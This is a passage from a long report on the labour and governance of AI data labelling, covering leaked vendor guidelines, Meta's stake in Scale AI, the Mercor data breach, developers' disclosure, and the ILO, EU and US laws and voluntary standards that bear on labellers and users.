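Publishing safety rules raises a different worry, because someone who knows exactly what the rules allow can word a harmful request to comply with them. This is a serious argument for withholding the details of rules on weapons, but a weak one for withholding rules that anyone can discover by rewording a question to a chatbot.

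Labellers may also need protection. A person who labels extremist propaganda has good reason to keep her name out of public documents. That justifies hiding names but not wages, countries or vendors, none of which would identify her in a workforce of thousands.

Most of these conflicts become milder when someone other than the public can examine the information. Bovens's forum can be an auditor or a court, which can review documents under a duty of confidentiality. Keeping information from competitors is therefore much less troubling if an independent person can still see it.

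### Documents left open on the web

In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI was running projects for its largest customers in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters reviewed 85 documents containing thousands of pages, some marked confidential (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). The documents included at least seven Google instruction manuals, which described problems with its chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should respond. Scale had tried to conceal its customers' identities, but some files still carried Google's branding. Other files covered Meta's standards for expressive speech and at least ten projects for xAI, including one with 700 prompts meant to improve conversation.

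Outsiders could also edit some of the files. A stranger could have changed an instruction, and labellers would have followed it without knowing, though nobody has reported that this happened. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta did not respond. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing its documents publicly.

A month later, journalists found two sets of documents that Surge AI had left publicly accessible. The magazine Inc. obtained an 83-page guideline called "Updated Safety Guidance", which *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (Blum, 2025) describes in detail. Surge told labellers that most of the changes in it allowed chatbots to do more than before. It suggested that labellers who kept marking answers as unsafe when they personally thought them fine were probably misreading the rules. A chatbot should refuse to explain "how do I break into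 an office building?" but could answer in general terms if the user asked how people do it. Labellers were to mark claims that AI would take over the world as unrelated to safety.

Surge took the guideline down after Inc. got in touch, and said the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research". That is hard to reconcile with its last update, on 16 July 2024, or with its introduction, which was written for labellers. The published accounts also don't establish which developer's models the rules were for. Inc. lists Google and OpenAI among Surge's customers, and Futurism adds Anthropic. If a rule in the guideline was bad (it barred medical advice in every case, for example), a reader could not tell which of these companies, if any, had approved it.

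The second discovery did involve a named developer. On 23 July 2025, Business Insider's *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI* (Price, 2025) reported on a spreadsheet of websites that Surge's labellers could use, or had to avoid, while improving Anthropic's Claude. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* counts more than 120 permitted sites, including Harvard and Bloomberg, and over 50 forbidden ones, including the New York Times, Reddit and Stanford. It suggests copyright as the most likely reason for the bans, but that can't be the whole explanation, because many of the permitted sites restrict copying too. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell and Morningstar told Business Insider that they had no agreement allowing Anthropic to use their material for training.

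An Anthropic spokesperson said the vendor had created the spreadsheet "without our involvement" and that Anthropic had not known it existed until that day. Surge declined to comment on this point, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*, but said it took data security seriously and restricted documents where possible.

If Anthropic's account is right, a vendor decided which sources labellers could rely on when improving Claude, and Anthropic found out from a journalist. The account is quite plausible, since vendors routinely write their own training material. But by Thompson's test it is a poor excuse, because a developer should expect vendors to fill gaps in the instructions. A developer can also easily prevent the problem by requiring the vendor to hand over every instruction it gives to labellers and reading them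 before the work starts.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale had left its documents open by accident. That same month, Meta gave Scale's customers a more lasting concern by paying more than $14 billion for 49 per cent of the company. The shares carry no votes, and Scale remained a separate business, but its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on "superintelligence", meaning AI more capable than any human.

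A labelling vendor learns a lot about its customers, which makes secrecy difficult. The prompts show which abilities a developer is working on, and the guidelines show what the developer's current model does badly. The size and deadline of an order suggest how much a project matters and when the model is due, and the languages suggest where the developer hopes to sell it. Anyone who read Google's manuals for Bard would have learned a lot about Google's problems at the time.

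Scale could bar Meta from its files, but a departing executive would still remember what he had learned. No public evidence shows that Wang or Scale passed any customer's secrets to Meta. But a customer would have little chance of detecting a leak, so it would not need such evidence to decide to leave. If switching vendors would cost a developer $20 million and a leak would cost it $1 billion in lost advantage, switching makes sense if it thinks the chance of a leak is above 2 per cent.

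Later that month, Ticong cited a Reuters report that Google and Microsoft were backing away from Scale, though neither company had confirmed it. OpenAI had begun to leave before Meta's investment, so its exit is weak evidence of alarm about Meta. Scale insisted that nothing had changed on its side, which may be true of its own conduct but could not reassure customers worried about Meta's interests.

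Meta still owns 49 per cent of Scale. Jason Droege replaced Wang as Scale's chief executive in 2025, and Francis deSouza took over in July 2026. Meta did not buy all its labels from Scale, as it was also a customer of Mercor.

Much of the problem would exist without Meta, because the managers of a vendor that serves rival developers know things about each developer that the others would pay to learn. An investor that also competes with those developers adds a stronger motive to use that knowledge. A developer can protect itself by splitting a project among vendors so that none sees the whole, or by hiding its name from labellers. Hiding the name is probably one reason Katya heard only about "the client", and it puts part of the burden of protecting the developer's secrets on people like her.

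### The Mercor breach

Spreading work across vendors also creates more places where it can leak. In late March 2026, attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free, open-source library that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) describes a "poisoned" update to the library, which brought the attackers' code into the systems of companies that installed it. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Fortune's report links the attack to a hacking group called TeamPCP.

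The Next Web (2026) puts the stolen data at about four terabytes, based on court filings and the hackers' own claims:

- 939 gigabytes of source code for Mercor's platform
- a user database of 211 gigabytes
- roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents

The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 current and former contractors and customers. Hackers often exaggerate, but three terabytes is consistent with 40,000 people, since it comes to 75 megabytes each, about the size of a low-quality 20-minute video interview. TechCrunch reporters reviewed a sample, which, according to Futurism, referred to Slack data and included videos that appeared to show Mercor's AI talking to contractors.

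Mercor has since confirmed in a notice on its website that the incident compromised sensitive personal data, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. It is much less clear whether the attackers also got developers' training secrets. Fortune described as unconfirmed the reports that they had obtained customers' datasets and details of secret projects.

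Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The pause protected Meta but immediately hurt the labellers. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says that contractors on Meta's projects could not log hours, and that managers in at least one project channel told them only that the scope was being reassessed. Some of them may have had their identity documents stolen and lost their income within the same fortnight, without their managers telling them that the two events were connected.

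Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed one of the first lawsuits on 1 April, on behalf of everyone whose data the hackers had obtained, arguing that Mercor had failed to maintain basic protections (Claim Depot, *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*). By 23 April there were at least seven proposed class actions (PYMNTS, *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, 2026). The law firm Hausfeld and a second firm filed one of them in California on 21 April (Hausfeld, *Mercor Data Breach*).

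Beyond the breach itself, plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, used recorded job interviews to train AI, and trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Plaintiffs in one suit also allege that Mercor shared background checks with partners in violation of federal rules. Mercor told the Wall Street Journal that it strongly disputed these "speculative claims" and complied with all relevant laws.

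These wider allegations could matter more than the theft, because they concern things Mercor is said to have done on purpose. They could also affect its customers, because a developer that received screen recordings would find it harder to argue that it couldn't see how the contractors worked.

So far, the breach has done Mercor little visible commercial harm. In June its annualised gross revenue passed $2 billion, four months after it first reached $1 billion, Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports. On 10 November it announced $750 million in new investment at a valuation of $20 billion, twice the previous figure (PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026)). Developers want more experts than Mercor can supply, so punishing it by leaving would also hurt them. Any heavy penalty for what happened to its contractors' data would probably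 have to come from the courts or a regulator.

### What developers publish

None of the information above about guidelines, source lists or stolen files came from developers' own reports, which used to contain more. Chalkidis used ten questions to assess the published documents on six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. One question was how the company hired, selected and prepared its labellers. Chalkidis graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete enough to meet the standards of open science).

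Only the GPT, Claude and Llama families had good documentation, and only for their early models. OpenAI reported that 53 per cent of InstructGPT's labellers were in Southeast Asia and 17 per cent in the United States, and that three quarters were under 35. It published nothing comparable for GPT-4 or later models. Anthropic described its early labellers in similar detail and released about 160,000 of their comparisons. No other company in the survey released such data for its main models. The documents on Gemma and Qwen don't describe how Google or Alibaba found their labellers. Chalkidis calls this pattern "labor obfuscation", meaning hiding how much a product depends on human work.

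The phrase suggests an intention to hide, but Chalkidis also offers less sinister explanations: developers' reports now concentrate on new abilities, the basic method may have changed too little to be worth describing again, and models now generate much of the training data. Mercor's revenue makes the last explanation less persuasive, because it suggests that developers are buying much more human work, at least from experts. The survey is a working paper by one person, who also did the grading, so the exact scores deserve some caution. But the decline is obvious from the documents even without the grades.

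The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers more companies and more subjects. It gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information that the company discloses. In the December 2025 edition, three of the 100 directly concerned human data work: the sources of newly created human data, the instructions given to workers, and the workers' pay, location and protections. IBM scored 95 overall, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had also changed which companies they scored and made the criteria more demanding.

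These totals are a poor guide to openness about labellers, because a company could disclose nothing on the three labour questions and still score 97. In the first edition, in 2023, the ten companies satisfied on average only 17 per cent of the criteria on data labour, which was among the weakest areas. The answers to the three labour questions are a better basis than the total for judging how a developer treats labellers.

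Developers publish a good deal about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec and Anthropic its constitution for Claude, and outsiders can compare a chatbot's answers with these documents. But neither one includes the instructions a vendor gives its labellers, and Surge's list of websites shows that those instructions can differ from what the developer has published.

On the labellers themselves, the companies' statements vary a good deal in how much anyone could verify.

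| Developer and document | What the company states | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 system card | It uses only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its wellness standards | Very little, without the platforms' names, the pay or the standards |
| Google, report on the first Gemini models | It follows practices based on guidance from the Partnership on AI; its vendors must pay at least a local living wage | The guidance is public, and a labeller could compare her pay with a published estimate of the living wage |
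| Meta, Llama 4 model card | It combines human data "from our vendors" with model-generated data | Only that Meta uses vendors |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 system card | Its training data includes material from human trainers | Nothing about vendors, pay or conditions |

Google's statement is the best of these because it includes a standard that someone could show Google had broken. But it is old, and a labeller could use it only if she knew she was working for Google. Anthropic's statement is more current and describes the kinds of work involved, but it gives no figure for what counts as "fair". In its earlier document for Claude 3, which Chalkidis quotes, Anthropic wrote that the platforms were "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". This describes the arrangement accurately, and it also implies that a dissatisfied labeller should take her complaint to the platform.

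A developer could publish much more without helping its competitors. For example, it could disclose the lowest hourly rate its labellers earn, counting waiting time, and the countries where they live, without revealing anything about its next model. It could also receive labellers' complaints without telling them its name. The vendor could give each project a code, and an independent body could forward complaints that quote the code to the right developer. Katya could then have reached the company whose AI she was training.

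## Laws and standards that reach beyond the vendor

Developers are mostly not required to publish their labellers' pay or take their complaints, because contracts and ordinary employment law usually leave those matters to the vendor. Several newer laws and voluntary standards could apply further up the supply chain. They differ in whom they bind, including whether they bind the developer, and in whether they address labellers' welfare, label quality or both.

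### The ILO convention on platform work

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work, Convention No. 193. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the convention covers online tasks such as data labelling and content moderation as well as taxi rides and deliveries.

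Article 1 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines three parties. A digital labour platform is a company or person that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at someone's request. A platform worker is anyone who does that work, whether as an employee or a contractor. An intermediary supplies workers to the platform, through contracts with both the platform and the workers or as a link in a subcontracting chain. Outlier would be a platform, and an agency that hired labellers on its behalf would be an intermediary. The developer that ordered the labels would be the "recipient or requestor".

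The convention gives no duties to developers that receive the work. Article 6 mentions clients only as people who might harass a worker. Article 4 requires governments to decide who is responsible for preventing injuries, and its list of candidates ends with "other relevant actors". A government could use that phrase to include developers, but doesn't have to. Article 24(3), the main provision on sharing responsibility, covers only platforms and intermediaries. A developer would have a platform's duties only if it ran one, as Amazon does with Mechanical Turk.

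Some outsourcing firms may fall outside the convention too. A firm whose supervisors hand out the work and decide whom to dismiss could argue that it uses no automated decision-making. The convention doesn't define the term, so a court might decide that software choosing the next passage in a labeller's queue counts. Governments can also exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers if they give reasons. The International Trade Union Confederation warned of this risk when the convention passed, according to The Straits Times' *World’s first gig economy treaty adopted at UN labour organisation*.

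For labellers on the platforms it does cover, three parts of the convention would help most:

- **Safety and health (Articles 4 and 5).** Governments must act to prevent work-related injury and disease. A worker may leave a situation that she reasonably believes is an imminent and serious danger to her life or health, without "undue consequences".
- **Employment status (Article 9).** Governments must ensure that workers are classified correctly, mainly on the facts of how they work and are paid.
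- **Automated decisions (Article 15).** A worker can ask for a written explanation of a decision that seriously harms her access to work, and for a review if the platform withholds her pay or closes her account. The platform must provide "appropriate human involvement".

De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads these provisions generously. He argues that an online worker could stop viewing harmful content if the platform had not protected her from it, and that a review must involve a person who can reverse the decision. His view of reviews is persuasive, since having a program rerun its own calculation adds very little scrutiny. The right to stop work is harder to apply to labelling, because distress from reading about abuse tends to build up over weeks and no single passage may look like an imminent danger. De Stefano discloses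 that he assisted the workers' side in the negotiations. He also notes that the article on automated decisions was negotiated behind closed doors, which left little record of what the negotiators meant.

The convention does less for pay, because Article 10 guarantees a minimum wage only to employees. For contractors, governments need only "give consideration" to one. The National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) nevertheless tells American companies that the minimum-wage protection applies whatever a worker's status. Most platform labellers are contractors, at least on paper, so classification under Article 9 could matter more to their income than Article 10. The convention does not cover the quality of the work that platforms sell.

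The convention is also not yet in force. It binds only countries that ratify it, and takes effect 12 months after the second ratification. No country appears to have ratified it by early December 2026, so it could not take effect before December 2027. The United States voted against it and is unlikely to ratify it. American platforms would still have to comply in countries that ratify it, because Article 24 covers platforms that operate in a country's territory and people who work there.

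Under Article 19, the law of the country where the work is done should also "preferably" govern the worker's terms. This weakens, but does not forbid, a clause that sends a Kenyan labeller to an American arbitrator. De Stefano argues that such a clause should fail if it makes bringing a claim impractical, because Article 21 provides for easy access to effective remedies for workers.

### The EU's rules for platforms

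*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, is more detailed. It applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters, so it covers an Outlier contributor in Milan but not one in Nairobi.

The EU's platform work directive defines a platform more broadly than the ILO does in one respect, since automated monitoring is enough even if people make the decisions. The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that many companies outside the gig economy may qualify. Covalen, a Dublin firm that does work for Meta, including AI training, may be one of them. Silva reports that its staff went on strike in January 2026 for union recognition and better wages, leave and redundancy terms. If Covalen uses software to monitor them, it may have a platform's duties as well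 as an ordinary employer's.

The directive would change several practices that labellers complain about. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. The rules on data and account closures generally protect contractors as well as employees.

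Platforms also must not use automated systems to process data about a worker's private conversations or emotional state. Outlier warns in its terms that its screenshots may capture private messages, which seems hard to reconcile with this ban. A check that compares a worker's face with her own identity document is probably still lawful, because the ban on biometric identification applies to searches of a database of other people.

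Platforms can't escape these duties by using intermediaries. Governments must give workers hired through an intermediary the same protection as those hired directly, where appropriate by making the platform and the intermediary jointly liable, so that a worker can claim the full sum from either. Poland's draft law would go further and apply the presumption of employment directly to intermediaries.

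The directive imposes nothing comparable on the customer. A platform must tell the authorities how many people work through it, on what terms, and which intermediaries it uses. On request, it must also give the workers' average hours and income. It does not have to name its clients routinely, so a labour inspector could learn what Outlier's Italian contributors earn without learning whose model they are training. The directive also sets no standard for labels.

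Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to an EUobserver count reported in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Several others had partial measures, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employee status. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) found in late November that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft.

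An EU directive is addressed to governments, and a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until her country has passed a law to implement it. The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline for doing so to court, and the court can fine them, but this does not help a labeller in the meantime. The GDPR, on which noyb's complaints against Scale AI rely, applies directly in every member state.

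### A duty that starts with the buyer

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers and to act on what they find. It covers suppliers' work on developing a product or service, so it should cover labelling. It is the clearest example of a law that could make a developer answer for the welfare of labellers anywhere in the world.

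In February 2026 the EU cut the directive back before it had taken effect. Noerr's *CSDDD* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main changes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
| Non-EU companies covered | €450 million in EU turnover | €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Cap on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
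| Victims' right to damages | Common rules across the EU | Left to national law |

The directive's duties now begin on 26 July 2029. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are large enough to be covered, and other leading developers may be large enough by then. Few labelling vendors sell €1.5 billion of services in Europe, so the directive would bind the customer but usually not the vendor.

A developer's duties would be fairly modest. Under the European Union's amending directive, a company first uses reasonably available information to identify the general areas where harm is most likely, generally without asking suppliers. It then examines the areas where harm looks both likely and severe. It may question a supplier with fewer than 5,000 employees only if it cannot reasonably get the answer elsewhere. A company that takes appropriate steps and still misses an abuse faces no penalty.

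These limits would probably matter less for labelling than for many other kinds of work, because evidence of psychological harm is already public. After the reports about Sama and the lawsuits against Scale AI, a developer could hardly conclude that such harm was unlikely, so it would have grounds to ask vendors about quotas, counselling and exposure to disturbing material.

If a severe harm continued after all other measures had failed, the developer would have to suspend its relationship with the supplier, while working with it towards a solution where possible. This is better for workers than an immediate exit, though a suspension would still leave them without tasks.

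The directive also requires companies to accept complaints from people harmed by their supply chains. This would let a labeller in Kenya complain directly to the developer, if she knew which developer it was. Katya, who heard only about "the client", could not have done so. Silva describes the directive as a possible way to hold companies accountable despite the cuts. That seems right, but a labeller who wants compensation will still need a national law that provides it.

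### What the AI Act requires of labels

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with labels more directly than any of these labour laws. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software for choosing job applicants. Under Article 10, the provider of such a system must have suitable practices for preparing its data, including annotation and labelling. The provider must also describe the labelling procedures in the system's technical documentation. Article 25 requires the provider and the companies that supply tools, services, components or processes for the system to set out in a written agreement the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

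A labelling vendor could well be such a supplier, and the agreement might then require it to hand over every instruction it gives to labellers. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2026.

However, a general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, and the rules for general-purpose models are looser. Developers must document where their training data came from and how they obtained, selected and curated it, and must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. For the most powerful models, they must also describe their adversarial testing and how they adapted the model through alignment and fine-tuning. A regulator could use these provisions to ask about human feedback, but they don't mention labelling procedures by name or require a developer to record which vendor produced a label or which version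 of the guideline the vendor used.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It therefore has strong enforcement powers, but no clear standard for judging labels.

The Act sets no rules on labellers' wages or exposure to disturbing material. It may still help them, because its high-risk list includes AI used to recruit people, allocate tasks based on their behaviour and evaluate their performance. An AI avatar that interviews a labeller in Europe, or a program that ranks her, could count as high-risk. The vendor would then have duties towards her as a person affected by AI, though her work training AI would not itself entitle her to these protections.

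### Whether a bad label can make a product defective

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) might provide compensation to a person injured by a chatbot, which none of these other laws does. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems and software sold as an online service among them, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) explains that an AI developer counts as a manufacturer.

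Suppose labellers approve answers that describe methods of suicide, and the resulting model gives such an answer to a user, who is injured. To claim under the directive, the user would have to prove that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, that he suffered damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused the damage. Covered damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to mental health, but not purely financial loss.

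A claimant would not have to prove that anyone was careless or identify the label responsible. A court could order the developer to disclose evidence. It could also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity made either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant showed that it was at least likely.

This means the user doesn't have to trace the fault to one vendor. He claims against the developer, which has to work out whose labels were wrong. He could still lose if he can't prove causation, which is often hard in cases of self-harm.

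Suing the vendor would be much harder. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, and a component can be intangible or a digital service that the product needs to function. A vendor could argue that its labels are information, which the directive does not treat as a product in itself, and that they shape a model during training but are not part of what the user receives. A court might accept a complete training dataset as a component, but an individual label seems very unlikely to qualify.

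Even if labels did count as a component, the vendor would have a defence if the fault lay in the manufacturer's instructions. If OpenAI's guideline produces a model that refuses everything or nothing, OpenAI should pay. But a vendor that knowingly delivered spam labels would probably answer only to the developer, under a contract the injured user could not enforce.

### Kenya's bill

Kenya's outsourcing bill would make the vendor responsible for its employees' claims. The bill covers worker welfare, not label quality, and unlike the due diligence directive, it places no express duty on the client.

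Convention No. 193 would not necessarily fill that gap. If Kenya ratified it, the country could still leave out developers or choose to include them, since ILO conventions set only minimum standards.

### American laws on frontier AI

Three American states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow at the start of 2027. Unlike most labour laws, all three bind developers directly. They address severe danger to the public by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they do not regulate data vendors as such or set standards for labelling.

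A vendor's work could still come under scrutiny indirectly. Under SB 53, a large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it follows its own framework. If a developer promised in its framework that qualified biologists would test a model for help with weapons, and a vendor supplied people whose degrees nobody had checked, the developer might have to answer to California's attorney general. A developer that promises nothing about its testers avoids this problem. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and an auditor could ask to see the testers' credentials.

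SB 53 would rarely apply to an ordinary labelling mistake. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A bad answer to one suicidal user falls well below that threshold, and an injured user cannot sue under the law.

### Whether a labeller can safely report a danger

Labellers may notice a danger before anyone else. For example, a red-teamer might report that a model gives workable instructions for a nerve agent, and her supervisor might tell her to mark the answer as acceptable. Whether she can safely report the problem to anyone else depends on where she works and who hired her.

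SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably not protect a vendor's contractors, because they cover only employees of the developer whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a breach of the law, including a vendor's own staff, but not genuine contractors.

New York's general whistleblower law is more useful to a labeller than its AI law. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law covers many individual contractors as well as employees, and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois's general whistleblower law uses a three-part test of employment similar to California's ABC test, so some platform labellers there may qualify as employees even if their contracts call them contractors.

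The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend protection to independent contractors nationwide. It would cover reports of serious dangers from AI even where nobody had broken a law, and would stop companies from forcing these disputes into arbitration. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

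The EU offers whistleblowers the broadest protection. Its 2019 directive covers self-employed people and anyone working under the supervision of a company's contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. A vendor's labellers fit that description. Since August 2026 the directive has also applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act.

However, it covers only certain areas of EU law. It would protect a labeller who reported that a platform was leaking users' personal data, but generally not one who reported low pay. Labellers outside Europe would also struggle to use it, because a European court cannot easily make an American platform reopen the account of a worker in Nairobi.

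Confidentiality agreements restrict reporting less than they appear to. American trade secret law gives people, including contractors, immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. Companies are supposed to mention this immunity in their agreements if they want to claim the full range of damages. The immunity would not cover posting the same document online or sending it to a journalist.

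### The Partnership on AI's guidelines

Voluntary standards can cover matters that legislators have left alone. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group whose members include developers and campaign groups, published guidelines for buying data work in 2022. They are addressed to the developer and deal with both welfare and quality. A team that buys labels should:

- choose a payment model that gives every worker at least a local living wage;
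- run a pilot before the main project;
- choose people suited to the task;
- give them tested instructions and training;
- give them a regular way to communicate with the team.

These recommendations depend on one another. Suppose a pilot shows that the typical labeller needs six minutes for a comparison, and the local living wage is $4 an hour. A rate of 40 cents a comparison earns her that wage. But a careful colleague who takes nine minutes earns only $2.67 an hour, so a developer that wants to pay everyone a living wage has to base the rate on its slower workers' speed or pay by the hour. The pilot also shows which instructions people misunderstand before there are many labels to discard.

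DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, worked with the Partnership to put the guidelines into practice, and the two published a case study in 2022. They produced tools for research teams, including a checklist for instructions, a list of local living wages and a table for comparing vendors. The case study is evidence that a large developer changed its procedures, but it is weak evidence about what happened to workers, because the organisations that designed the system also wrote the study, and the main results were new documents and processes.

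More recent accounts from Google's suppliers suggest that not every part of the company follows the guidelines in practice. The revised instruction told GlobalLogic's raters to judge what they could of answers outside their field, which is hard to reconcile with choosing people suited to the task. Those raters may have worked for a different part of Google from the teams in the case study, but outsiders cannot tell because Google does not publish which projects follow the guidelines. It also does not publish what happens if a vendor pays less than a living wage.

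Silva reports that Microsoft assessed the human rights effects of its AI supply chain and identified risks of low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions for data workers. The assessment was useful, partly because Microsoft can't easily claim later that it didn't know about these risks. But without more information about vendors and oversight, outsiders can't tell what Microsoft did about them.

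### Fairwork's scores

Fairwork, a project of the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, assesses platforms from outside and scores them out of 10. Pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation are each worth two points, one for meeting a basic standard and another for meeting a higher one. For pay, the basic standard is the local minimum wage and the higher standard is a living wage. Researchers review documents, interview and survey workers, and interview managers. They award a point only if they find enough evidence for it.

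Silva found that Fairwork had assessed four of the 30 vendors on SOMO's map. All four scored below 5. Only two guaranteed the minimum wage, none guaranteed a living wage, and only one protected workers' freedom of association. Fairwork's surveys also found that online workers in poorer countries had substantially worse conditions than those in richer ones, even when they did the same tasks for the same client and performed as well or better.

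Four companies out of 30 cannot represent the industry. A low score also doesn't prove mistreatment, because a company loses the point if it pays properly but cannot or will not show it. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which is reasonable when only the company has the payroll records.

Scale AI told SOMO that Fairwork's evaluation was "overly subjective in key areas". It said it had made meaningful investments in contributors' experience and that its safeguards kept earnings at or above the local minimum wage. The objection has some force on questions such as whether management treats people fairly, but much less on pay, a question Scale could settle by publishing its figures.

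Appen replied that it had since introduced pay rates meant to give all contributors at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage, and that people on sensitive projects could use wellness services on demand. If the new rates work as described, they are an improvement. Appen's statement does not show that Fairwork caused the change, and workers' organising and press coverage may have mattered as much.

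Fairwork cannot fine a platform or order it to pay anyone, and it does not assess label quality. Its scores may become more influential when the due diligence directive applies in 2029. The directive lets companies use independent reports to identify abuses, so a developer could have to explain why it ignored a score of 2 out of 10. Until then, a developer can require a minimum score in its contracts.

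### A labeller in Nairobi and a user in Spain

Suppose a labeller in Nairobi works from home as a contractor for an American platform. She rates replies to suicidal users for a large Californian developer. The developer's policy allows fiction about suicide as long as it contains no method, but the guideline she receives omits that condition. She marks hundreds of answers as safe, including some that describe methods. The material distresses her, she slows down, and an automated check closes her account with $60 unpaid. Months later, a user in Spain asks the finished chatbot for a story, finds a method in it and injures himself.

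| Instrument | What the labeller gets | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| ILO Convention No. 193 | Nothing yet; if Kenya ratifies it, reasons for the closure and a review by the platform | Nothing |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Nothing, because she works outside the EU | Nothing |
| EU due diligence directive | From July 2029, a way to complain to the developer | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Nothing on pay or health | A regulator that can demand the developer's records |
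| EU product liability directive | Nothing | A claim against the developer for his injury |
| Kenya's bill | Possibly employee status and a claim, if the platform counts as an outsourcing firm | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | A published safety framework, but no damages |
| EU whistleblower directive | Doubtful protection if she reports the faulty guideline | An earlier correction, if someone reports it in time |
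| Partnership on AI guidelines | A living wage, if the developer follows them | A better chance that a pilot catches the error |
| Fairwork | A public score to cite, if Fairwork has assessed the platform | Nothing |

The user has a reasonable case, and he doesn't need to know the platform exists. If he wins €80,000, the developer could try to recover it from the platform, but the platform would point out that its labellers followed the guideline. The developer would probably bear the loss, which is fair, since its staff could have compared the guideline with the policy.

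The labeller is in a much weaker position. She can argue under existing Kenyan law that she was really an employee, and the rulings against Meta suggest that a Kenyan court might hear a claim against a foreign company. But she would have to pay a lawyer to recover $60, or prove that the work caused her illness, and none of the newer laws or standards yet gives her a simpler way to claim.

Her account could help the user, because she saw the instruction that caused the error. His lawyers can ask a court to order the developer to disclose the guideline, but nobody has to tell her that someone was hurt.

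## Bringing the work in-house or giving it to AI

The labeller in Nairobi judges by one company's rules but is paid by another. If a developer employs its labellers itself, the same company sets the rules and pays them. A developer can also buy fewer labels by having an AI model do much of the judging.

### xAI's tutors

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has hundreds of labellers of its own, whom it calls AI tutors. Its rivals typically rely on contractors from outside firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026).

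Direct employment closes several gaps. A tutor knows whose model she is training and doesn't need a joint-employment ruling to establish who owes her wages. The developer can see who made each label and how long it took. A manager needs the developer's approval to drop a round of review, as in Hart and colleagues' model. California's SB 53 might also give whistleblower protection to a tutor who assesses catastrophic risks, but probably not to a vendor's contractor.

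All this assumes that the tutor is an employee. xAI's *AI Tutor* (2026), a job advertisement from September, lists the role as full-time, part-time or contractor, so some people who work directly for xAI may still have to argue about whether they are employees.

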